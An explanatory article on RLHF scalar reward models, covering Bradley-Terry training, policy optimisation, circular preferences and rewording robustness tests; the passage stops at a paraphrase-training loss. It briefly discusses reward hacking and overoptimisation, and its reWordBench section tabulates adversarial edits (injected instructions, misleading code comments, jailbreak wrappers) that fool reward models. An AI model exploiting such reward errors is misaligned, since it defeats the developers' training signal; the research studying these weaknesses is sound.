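# Why learned scalar reward models generalise poorly across text and across base models, and what that implies for RLHF stability

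## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses two at a time. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the first model, the policy, so that its responses score higher. Researchers first used the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without having to write a formula for the desired behaviour. It became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

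The classic version of RLHF uses a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number per response. In this phase, the policy learns about human preference only through that number, so its reliability on unfamiliar text and with unfamiliar language models matters.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that somebody preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe most later work took as its starting point. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Some newer datasets add artificial pairs. At Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, assembled 82,000 pairs, some of which they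 made by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. They used its fluent but misdirected answer as the worse response and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt as the better one.

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called its backbone. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To make a scalar reward model, engineers replace the output layer with a linear layer that has one output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) implements this new layer in one line of code. The score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, usually the one at the last token of the response. Training sets these weights and also adjusts the backbone.

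Nobody tells the reward model what score a response ought to get, since the labels only record which of two responses won. The link between scores and labels comes from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

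Suppose the two scores are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the first response. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all pairs. If the labeller chose the first response, the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the score gap nearly three times as strongly. Over tens of thousands of pairs, these adjustments raise the scores of the kinds of response that people chose and lower the scores of the kinds they rejected.

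Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the scores of all responses to a cooking question and subtract 3 from the scores of all responses to a legal one, and it would fit the preference data exactly as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general result that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the training objective described below.

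The data therefore do not set a zero point for any prompt. InstructGPT's developers shifted all scores by one constant so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero, but this does not align the scores of different prompts with one another. A score of 1.2 does not by itself mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response to another prompt that scored 0.9. The scores also have no fixed upper or lower limit. When Wang and colleagues wanted to penalise responses that strayed out of English, they could not be sure that any fixed score would be low enough, so they used the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

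### From a score to a trained policy

RLHF changes the policy π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, π_ref. The divergence is zero when both give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* says the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

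The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. The ratio is the same when the one-point difference is a reward model error.

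In practice nobody can compute this solution for a large model, because the rescaling covers every possible response. Engineers instead approximate it with a policy-gradient method. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, trains another network to predict the reward, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no such network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3.2, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2 become about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

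Subtracting the mean removes the problem of the missing zero point, because any amount added to all four scores cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so GRPO would have produced the same four numbers if the scores had differed by hundredths of a point in the same proportions. PPO has to learn a correction for the level of the scores, using its extra network, which can be hard to train. The level doesn't affect which policy is best, but *Direct Preference Optimization* points out that a policy gradient without this correction can have high variance and make learning unstable.

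Both methods use one number for the whole response. Wang and colleagues use a version of GRPO that gives every token in a response the same credit, whether the token belongs to the sentence that made the answer good or to padding. They also omit the KL penalty, so the formula above describes the standard objective but not every current training run.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not train the policy. The language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Because the language model is unchanged, even a badly mistaken reward model can only pick a response that the language model would sometimes have written anyway. Policy training has no such limit, because each update changes the responses that the reward model must score next.

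Rejection sampling, which is related to best-of-N, fine-tunes the model on the responses that the reward model selects. Lambert describes two ways of selecting them: taking the best response to each prompt, or taking the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. The second method has a problem. Because the preference data don't fix a zero point for each prompt's scores, a prompt can get more responses into the training set merely because its scores are higher overall.

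### Measuring a reward model

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of preference examples it orders correctly. With two responses per prompt, random guessing gets 50%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models scored 72.4% on preferences from the labelers who supplied their training data and 69.6% on preferences from other labelers. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another. Because labelers disagree this often, a perfect score on everyday preference data would mean fitting the quirks of individual labelers.

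Benchmarks avoid some of this noise by using responses that can be checked as right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares one correct response with three incorrect ones for most prompts, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The top model in its published ranking averaged 84.1 across six domains but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

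Ranking accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, and it counts a correctly ordered pair the same whether the scores differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. Developers also need to know how training against the reward model changes the policy. To check this, researchers compare the proxy reward, the learned score that training pushes up, with a reference reward, a better measure of quality used only for checking. The reference (often called the "gold" reward) may come from human ratings or from a stronger model. If the proxy keeps rising while the reference falls, the policy has begun to exploit errors in the learned score, which is known as overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues, who call their own reward model's score a proxy metric, found that reward models with low benchmark accuracy usually led to poor policies, though the most accurate one did not always lead to the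 best.

Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Most preference pairs are off-policy from the start because other models or people wrote the responses, and pairs sampled from the policy become off-policy as training changes it. The reward model is therefore trained on one collection of texts and used to score another, a difference called distribution shift. In RLHF, the training procedure itself keeps widening this difference.

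### Learned rewards beside checked ones

In 2022, RLHF centred on a learned scalar reward model. The training pipelines that developers published in 2025 and 2026 rely on it less, because much of the reward now comes from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs the code that the policy wrote. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this replacement as an attempt to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task well. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, and to use learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which no program can test.

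Some developers now train no reward model. Every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data for the language model Mellum 2 has a programmatic check, partly because noise in a learned reward could dominate the training signal, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Models meant for general conversation usually keep an RLHF stage, though developers disagree about where it belongs. Wang and colleagues ran it first, using a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters, because it made responses shorter and less repetitive, which helped the later training on mathematics and code. They excluded mathematical prompts from this stage because including them in early experiments had lowered the score on a competition-mathematics benchmark by 2%.

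At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last of the eight stages in *Rufus-Air* because they considered a preference reward the easiest kind to game and wanted the policy to train against it as briefly as possible. The stage still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6% to 53.0%. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also places RLHF after the stages with checkable rewards.

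Scalar reward models have also become less dominant within RLHF. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both use generative reward models, which write out a judgement as text, although the predecessor of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used the 72-billion-parameter scalar model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also uses a generative reward model, and its RLHF stage trains a single specialist, an "alignment teacher" with strong conversational skills. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) nevertheless found that scalar rewards were still the most common format, which it attributes to their simplicity and how easily reinforcement-learning algorithms can use them.

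### Three premises and two meanings of "base model"

RLHF rests on two assumptions that Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, make explicit: that a numerical score can express what a user wants, and that a machine-learning model can approximate this score. The case against scalar reward models disputes both and then draws a practical consequence. It has three premises:

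1. A single score discards much of what matters in a text.
2. Scores learned from preference pairs carry over poorly, both to new wording and to other language models.
3. These weaknesses make RLHF training unstable.

The premises need separate evidence, since each could be true without the next. A score can discard much of the information in a text and still be reliable, just as exam marks can rank essays consistently while conveying little about each one. A score could also fail on unfamiliar text without harming a training run, if the policy never produces such text. Wang and colleagues report the link between unfamiliar text and instability that the third premise requires. When RLHF prompts differed from those in the reward model's training data, training often became unstable or collapsed, so they drew the RLHF prompts from that data.

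In the second premise, the phrase "other language models", often written as "across base models", is ambiguous. It can refer to the backbone, the model from which developers build the reward model. Testing this involves changing the backbone while keeping the preference data fixed, then checking whether the scores change. The phrase can also refer to the policy, the model that the reward model is used to train. In that case, the test is to train different policies with the same finished reward model and compare how good they are after training.

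Malik and colleagues report that reward models built on different backbones had different strengths, even when the backbones belonged to the same family. They also report that RLHF results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy did not share a lineage, meaning the chain of training stages that produced each model. A reward model that does badly with one policy may therefore be poorly matched to that policy rather than built on a bad backbone, and it may work well with a more closely related policy.

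## What a single score keeps and loses

Critics of scalar reward models often start from the premise that one number cannot capture everything that makes a response good. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, call the scalar reward an "information bottleneck". Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that quality has several dimensions, such as helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, and that combining them into one score always discards information about how they trade off.

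Statements like these treat three separate losses of information as one. A preference label records only which of two texts won. The linear layer reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to one. Giving each text a single score also forces preferences to be transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. These losses need different remedies. More detailed labels would not let a scalar model represent a preference for C over A in that case, and a model that could represent it would still not learn why C won from labels that record only the winner.

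### What the label leaves out

A preference label records which of two texts a person preferred, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the texts are. It doesn't show which sentence led to the choice, how strong the preference was, or whether another person would have agreed.

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected some of the missing detail by having OpenAI's GPT-4o critique each response and mark the phrases that the critique praised or faulted. In one critique, GPT-4o noted that a summary left out a character's worry about having a manuscript rejected. It marked "200 page unpublished novel" as a good phrase and "first time author" as a poor one. A reward model trained on such data then wrote critiques and marked phrases itself, and every token in a marked phrase received a reward of +1 or −1. In summarisation, coding and question answering, policies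 trained this way did better than those trained by PPO on a scalar reward.

On summaries, only 58% of the tokens that the reward model marked as good were good according to the reference annotation. The method also both replaced bare labels with critiques and stopped giving every token in a response the same reward, and either change could account for the gain.

A single label leaves out how strong a preference is. With many labels, the Bradley–Terry model recovers that strength from the share of people who chose each response, but it doesn't recover who preferred what. A response that everyone finds middling and one that half of readers love and half dislike can win equally often, and they then get the same score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores instead. In one illustration from the paper, 100 scores drawn for a contested response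 fell into several separate clusters, while ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, gave the same score all 100 times. This single example doesn't establish that the clusters match real groups of readers.

### What the linear layer leaves out

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the last hidden state of a reward model a "preference representation". In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it has 4,096 numbers. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it depends only on the hidden state's position along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The hidden state can move any distance at right angles to that direction without changing the score.

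Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for clarity, each with a weight of 1. A user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. One response gives the right dose in dense jargon (accuracy 2, clarity −1). Another gives the wrong dose in plain prose (accuracy −1, clarity 2). Both score 1, so GRPO would give them the same advantage and push their probabilities in the same direction, even though the first response needs clearer writing and the second needs the correct dose.

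Real hidden states are messier, but *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) reports the same pattern in a working reward model. The model sometimes gave opposite responses similar scores, or scored them in the wrong order, even though its hidden states clearly separated them.

Equal scores for the two answers about painkillers would be correct if people were split evenly between them. In training, a reward model learns how much each quality of a response should count relative to the others. These trade-offs can vary with the prompt because the hidden state depends on the prompt as well as the response, so a backbone can learn to make accuracy count for more in a medical answer than in a poem. A score is harmful when the model gets a trade-off wrong even though the hidden state contained the information needed to correct it.

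Li and colleagues tested for this by using the reward model's hidden states in training. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and their method moved each response's score towards the scores of responses with similar hidden states before GRPO computed the advantages. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.3% to 42.9% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, and from 34.9% to 37.6% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

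One of their controls moved all eight scores towards the group mean by the same proportion, and the win rate hardly changed. That control is uninformative because GRPO's rescaling undoes any uniform shrinking. Their other controls are more useful. Judging similarity by the scores gave about the same result as ordinary GRPO, and judging it by the policy's hidden states gave part of the improvement. Shuffling the reward model's hidden states among the responses left the policy worse than ordinary GRPO did.

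The reward model's hidden states therefore contained usable information about preferences that its scores lacked. This is evidence that the learned linear layer summarised the hidden states badly. But the adjusted reward was still one number per response, and the experiment does not show whether a better single number would have been enough. It also used only one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B.

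### Preferences that run in a circle

No improvement to the linear layer would remove the requirement that preferences be transitive. The standard counterexample comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. Three people rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's preferences are transitive, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, against the majority.

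The Bradley–Terry model requires more than transitive preferences. It equates the score gap between two responses with the log-odds of preferring one to the other, and score gaps add up. If people prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, each gap is log 2. The gap between A and C must then be 2 log 2, so the model predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 70% of the time, their preferences are still transitive and a scalar can rank the responses correctly, but no scores can reproduce all three percentages.

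It is uncertain how often preference data contain circular preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have long debated whether individual people have them at all. In Condorcet's example, the circle arises from pooling the preferences of people whose individual preferences are not circular.

Language models, which now supply many preference labels, also make circular choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured how often 20 models did this and found it was rarer in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora questions. Part of the effect came from position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

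*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation close to Condorcet's. A model's repeated choices may come from several transitive orderings, and the cycle appears only when an analyst pools the choices. The paper's method recovers the separate orderings from the pooled data. Where this explanation holds, a developer could keep scalar scores by using a separate one for each ordering.

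### Dividing the error in two

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) connect the loss of detail with the problem of preference cycles. They compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows exactly what share of people prefer each response in every pair. Even this predictor has some loss, because people disagree. The excess loss is the reward model's loss minus the ideal predictor's loss.

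Let p be the true share of people who prefer y to y′. The reward model does not work from the texts directly but from a representation, such as the hidden state, and some pairs of responses may look identical in that representation. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same as this one. Averaged over pairs,

excess loss = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

The divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that the representation has erased. The divergence between q and the model's prediction is the agreement cost, which measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that scalar scores can produce.

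Their example has three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3: y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁. These are the percentages that Condorcet's three people produce. The log-odds of each preference are log 2, so the three together sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. For any scalar reward, the corresponding sum is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

The best scalar reward gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its loss on each pair is 0.057 higher than the ideal predictor's loss of 0.637. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, that difference is entirely agreement cost.

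Suppose the representation cannot distinguish y₁ from y₃. They must then get the same score, so the model predicts that y₁ beats y₃ half the time, when it actually wins a third of the time. Merging them also hides the circle. Against y₂, y₁ wins 2/3 of the time and y₃ wins 1/3, which averages to 1/2. Equal scores fit this average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the 0.057 is now entirely embedding loss.

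The same trade-off occurs on a larger scale. A coarse representation averages over many different responses, which pulls preferences towards 1/2 and smooths out circular preferences. A richer representation separates those responses. The embedding loss falls because fewer distinctions are erased, but the agreement cost tends to rise because one set of scores has to reconcile more comparisons.

Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be worse than one in between. However, a finer representation can increase the total excess loss only if the fitting is imperfect or the representation loses some old distinctions as it gains new ones. If it keeps every distinction in the coarser one and adds more, a model can compute from it any score that it could have computed before, so with perfect fitting the total excess loss cannot rise. In the three-response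 example, the loss stays at 0.057 throughout.

They tested the decomposition on three sets of human preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They used a small pretrained text encoder to turn each item into a list of features, and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which, given the qualification above, must partly reflect how they built the representations and fitted the scores.

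These tests fitted one score to each group of items with identical features and did not train a language model as a reward model. The loss of agreement they measured includes both circular preferences and transitive ones whose percentages do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If few people judged each pair, some apparent circles will also be due to chance. Still, the tests show that a scalar score fits real preference data less well as the representation becomes finer. How much this harms a large reward model has not been measured.

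Training adjusts the backbone and the linear layer together, but Dong and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee a good balance when the responses also shift towards higher scores from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the responses that still occur have the same score, at which point the reward model no longer ranks anything. In their ten-round simulation, the total excess loss increased.

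### Models that compare two texts

A model that reads both responses before judging them does not have to have transitive preferences. In Nash learning from human feedback, developed by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. It can give a probability of 2/3 to each of three preferences that form a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A.

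When preferences form a circle, no response is best, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. In the three-response circle, that policy produces each response a third of the time. A policy that always wrote y₁ would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always wrote y₃.

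They also consider a circle in which the groups of people make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population. The Nash policy produces one response 30.3% of the time and each of the others 34.8%. A scalar reward model gives one response a slightly higher score, and a policy that simply maximises the score produces only that response. If the smallest group grows slightly larger than the others, this score-maximising policy switches entirely to another response.

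The KL penalty reduces this contrast. With these group sizes, the highest and lowest fitted scores differ by only about 0.06. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy produces them about 44%, 32% and 24% of the time, which is still more lopsided than the Nash policy.

Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to depend less than a reward model does on which responses the training data contain. In the circle, suppose the data compare y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃, but never y₃ with y₁. Scores that fall by log 2 at each step fit these data perfectly, but they predict that y₁ beats y₃ 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If the data include all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the gap between y₁ and y₂ disappears even though people's preference between them has not changed. This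 problem does not arise if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A preference model trained without the comparison of y₃ with y₁ would also have no label for that pair, and Munos and colleagues accept that, with limited data, their model also depends on what it was trained on.

In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 picked the best Nash policy's summaries over an RLHF policy's about 60% of the time. They caution that the two policies relied on different learned models, and that they did not intend the comparison to show which method is better.

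Comparing responses in pairs is also expensive. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the judgement can depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It reads each response once and gives it a short list of numbers, an embedding. In the simplest version, the embedding has two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

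a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the formula, so their order cannot affect which one is preferred. If b is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score. If b can vary, the embeddings are arrows in a plane, and a response beats those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the circle, with each beating the next with probability 2/3.

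The full model uses several such planes and weights them according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough planes, it can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses. The model was almost perfectly accurate on a dataset they built from circular preferences, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than chance.

The general preference model also did better than the scalar model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt. Circular preferences cannot explain that result, because a scalar can fit any collection of separate pairs. The general preference model must have learned something from the data that the scalar model missed.

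A better model of preferences does not always produce a better policy. Umer and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a general preference model on the same data, with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first tried two existing methods that train the policy in rounds on estimated preferences. With one, replacing the scalar model with the general preference model lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 42.6% to 39.5%. With the other, the win rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%, and the average response grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens.

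Their own method reached a win rate of 56.5%, against 41.9% for GRPO with the scalar model. It calculates an advantage separately in each plane, puts these advantages on the same scale, and then adds them up. Normalising all the planes together lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and turning off a mechanism that rebalances the planes during training lowered it by 3.7. With one plane instead of three, the win rate was 44.2%. One plane can represent a circular preference among three responses, so the benefit of the extra planes is better evidence for keeping several dimensions of quality apart than for the importance of circular preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the transitive and circular parts of preference separately.

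### The case for one number

A single score can reproduce any transitive ranking of texts, however many considerations lie behind it, so the fact that quality has many dimensions does not show that a single score is inadequate. One way to construct such scores is to number all possible texts 1, 2, 3 and so on, give text n a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and set each text's score to the total weight of the texts ranked below it. If A ranks above B, then by transitivity A also ranks above everything below B, so A's score is higher by at least the weight of B. Tied texts have the same texts below them and get the same score.

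When preferences are transitive, some score ranks the texts correctly, and a reward model that ranks them wrongly has failed to learn it. More data, a better backbone or a different loss function might fix that. The loss function matters because the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to match preference percentages as well as order. Munos and colleagues cite an example in which Bradley–Terry scores get the order wrong even though the preferences are transitive. A developer can't ignore the percentages, because the optimal RLHF policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

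A second defence of scalars is that a policy update needs numbers anyway, to set how much more or less likely each response or token becomes. Nash learning multiplies its update by the response's win probability minus 1/2. Jia and colleagues have a language model compare two responses on criteria written for that pair, scoring each criterion from −2 to 2, and then take a weighted average of the scores. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train the policy so that the change in the relative log-probability of two responses matches the difference between their rewards. They add that the method can be extended to intransitive preferences. *Text2Grad* also converts its critiques to +1 and −1.

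These methods postpone the reduction to a single number, which can matter. A scalar reward model gives a text the same score whatever else the policy writes, but a pairwise method can score the text against the policy's current responses. If the policy mostly writes y₂, a pairwise method rewards y₁, which beats it. Once the policy mostly writes y₁, the method rewards y₃ instead. No fixed set of scores can do this. However, the policy may keep cycling through these responses. Munos and colleagues prevent this by comparing the policy with a mixture of itself and the initial policy, and they prove that the policy then converges for a finite set of responses.

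Scalars also have a statistical advantage. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates it with K responses to one prompt and n independent labels for every pair. The paper assumes that the true preferences fit a scalar, so response i beats response j with probability 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ, where rᵢ is the reward of response i. An unrestricted estimator treats each pair separately and uses the share of that pair's n labels that favour i. A scalar estimator estimates each response's reward from all K − 1 pairs that include it, so a label comparing i with a third response also improves the estimate for i against j.

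With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

√(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n) for the unrestricted estimator, and

√(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²) for the scalar estimator.

The bound for the unrestricted estimator is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the restricted estimator. Formenti and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit estimation errors during training, so a more expressive model may give the policy more error to exploit.

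The example compares only upper limits on the errors, and it assumes that the scalar model is right. When the model is wrong, some error remains however many labels there are. In the three-response circle, a scalar predicts 1/2 where the truth is 2/3, an error of 1/6. With δ = 0.05, the bound above guarantees that the unrestricted estimator does better once each pair has 87 labels. Preference datasets usually have only a few labels per pair, so a scalar can be more accurate even when the preferences are somewhat circular.

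Neither estimator closely resembles a neural network. A preference model built on a language model processes every text with the same weights, so it does not treat each pair separately, and what it learns from one comparison affects its predictions for others. Zhang and colleagues' embeddings fall between the two estimators because they represent each response with a few numbers instead of one, estimated from all of its comparisons.

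## Whether scores follow meaning or wording

A scalar can represent any transitive ranking of texts, but a reward model learns its scores from a limited set of preference pairs and must then score texts outside that set. Those texts can differ from the training texts in three ways, and each needs its own test.

The rewording test uses a prompt with a better and a worse response, and rewrites any of the three texts in a way that shouldn't change which response is better. The reward model passes if it scores the better response higher both before and after the rewrite. The new-response test uses prompts from the same source as the training data but responses from a different writer, such as a newer language model. The new-prompt test changes the source of the prompts, for example from Reddit posts to news articles, so the responses are new too.

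Every update in policy training tests the reward model on new responses, and also on new prompts if the RLHF prompts come from outside the preference data. A reward model can pass one kind of test and fail another. For example, a model that only counted words would pass any rewording test that preserved length, but it would fail on a policy that had learned to pad its answers.

### New prompts and new responses

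An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), changed the prompts, the responses or both. Besides accuracy, it measured calibration, which is how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match the share of pairs it gets right.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) also ran the two tests separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. To test new prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. To test new responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers and GPT-4 compare them.

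The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation (DPO) was less accurate than an ordinary scalar reward model in both tests. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model.

In a larger set of experiments that changed prompts and responses together, the two methods did about equally well on familiar data, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of cases. On unfamiliar data, it was ahead in more than 90% of cases. Both methods give each response a single number, so the output format cannot explain the difference.

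### Rewording a benchmark

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) runs the rewording test on pairs from RewardBench, using 28 kinds of change. Some follow a fixed template, such as putting spaces around punctuation or shifting each letter of the prompt 13 places in the alphabet. Others imitate everyday variation, with changes such as paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

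Few changes preserve meaning and quality perfectly. Putting quotation marks around a response, for instance, might make it slightly worse. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly checked whether reward models still ranked the two responses in the same order, since most of the changes affect both alike.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution happens to put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". One pair asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where side AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The better response subtracts 90° and 14° from 180° and boxes the result, 76°. The worse response puts 90 under the heading. In one of their changes to the benchmark, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics the same. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, ordered 95% of these pairs correctly before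 the swap and 73% after it, so its ranking flipped on more than a fifth of them.

They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, which take both responses as input and indicate which is better. The table gives the accuracy of one of the scalar models and two of the generative ones before and after seven of the changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 8B (generative) | Self-taught evaluator 70B (generative) |
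|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 90% → 89% | 89% → 88% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 95% → 80% | 84% → 79% |
| Better response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 79% | 92% → 87% |
| Prompt encoded by shifting letters 13 places | 91% → 66% | 92% → 77% | 92% → 78% |
| "Bad" after each line of the better code, "good" after each line of the worse | 93% → 22% | 97% → 21% | 98% → 63% |
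| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | 93% → 15% | 97% → 62% | 98% → 81% |
| Harmful request wrapped in a "jailbreak" story | 91% → 90% | 91% → 96% | 91% → 8% |

Paraphrasing is closer than most of these changes to what a policy might do, and it lowered the accuracy of the scalar Skywork model from 91% to 75%. The accuracy of InternLM2-20B-Reward, another scalar model, fell from 88% to 80%. Some of this loss may come from faulty paraphrases, since Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand.

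An accuracy of 22% is well below chance, so the misleading comments usually reversed the ranking. The score responded to the meaning of the comments, which had no bearing on whether the code worked. Strange text alone doesn't explain the reversal, because adding "bad" to both programs left the Skywork scalar model's accuracy at 93%. The encoded prompts instead test whether a reward model can decode them, since it cannot identify which response answers a prompt it cannot decode.

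The changes also altered how the models ranked by accuracy. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Even when the order within a pair stayed the same, the scores often changed a lot, which may make policy training less stable.

### Training on paraphrases

To repair the damage, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. Their training data supplied a quality score s for each response, so the loss was

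(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

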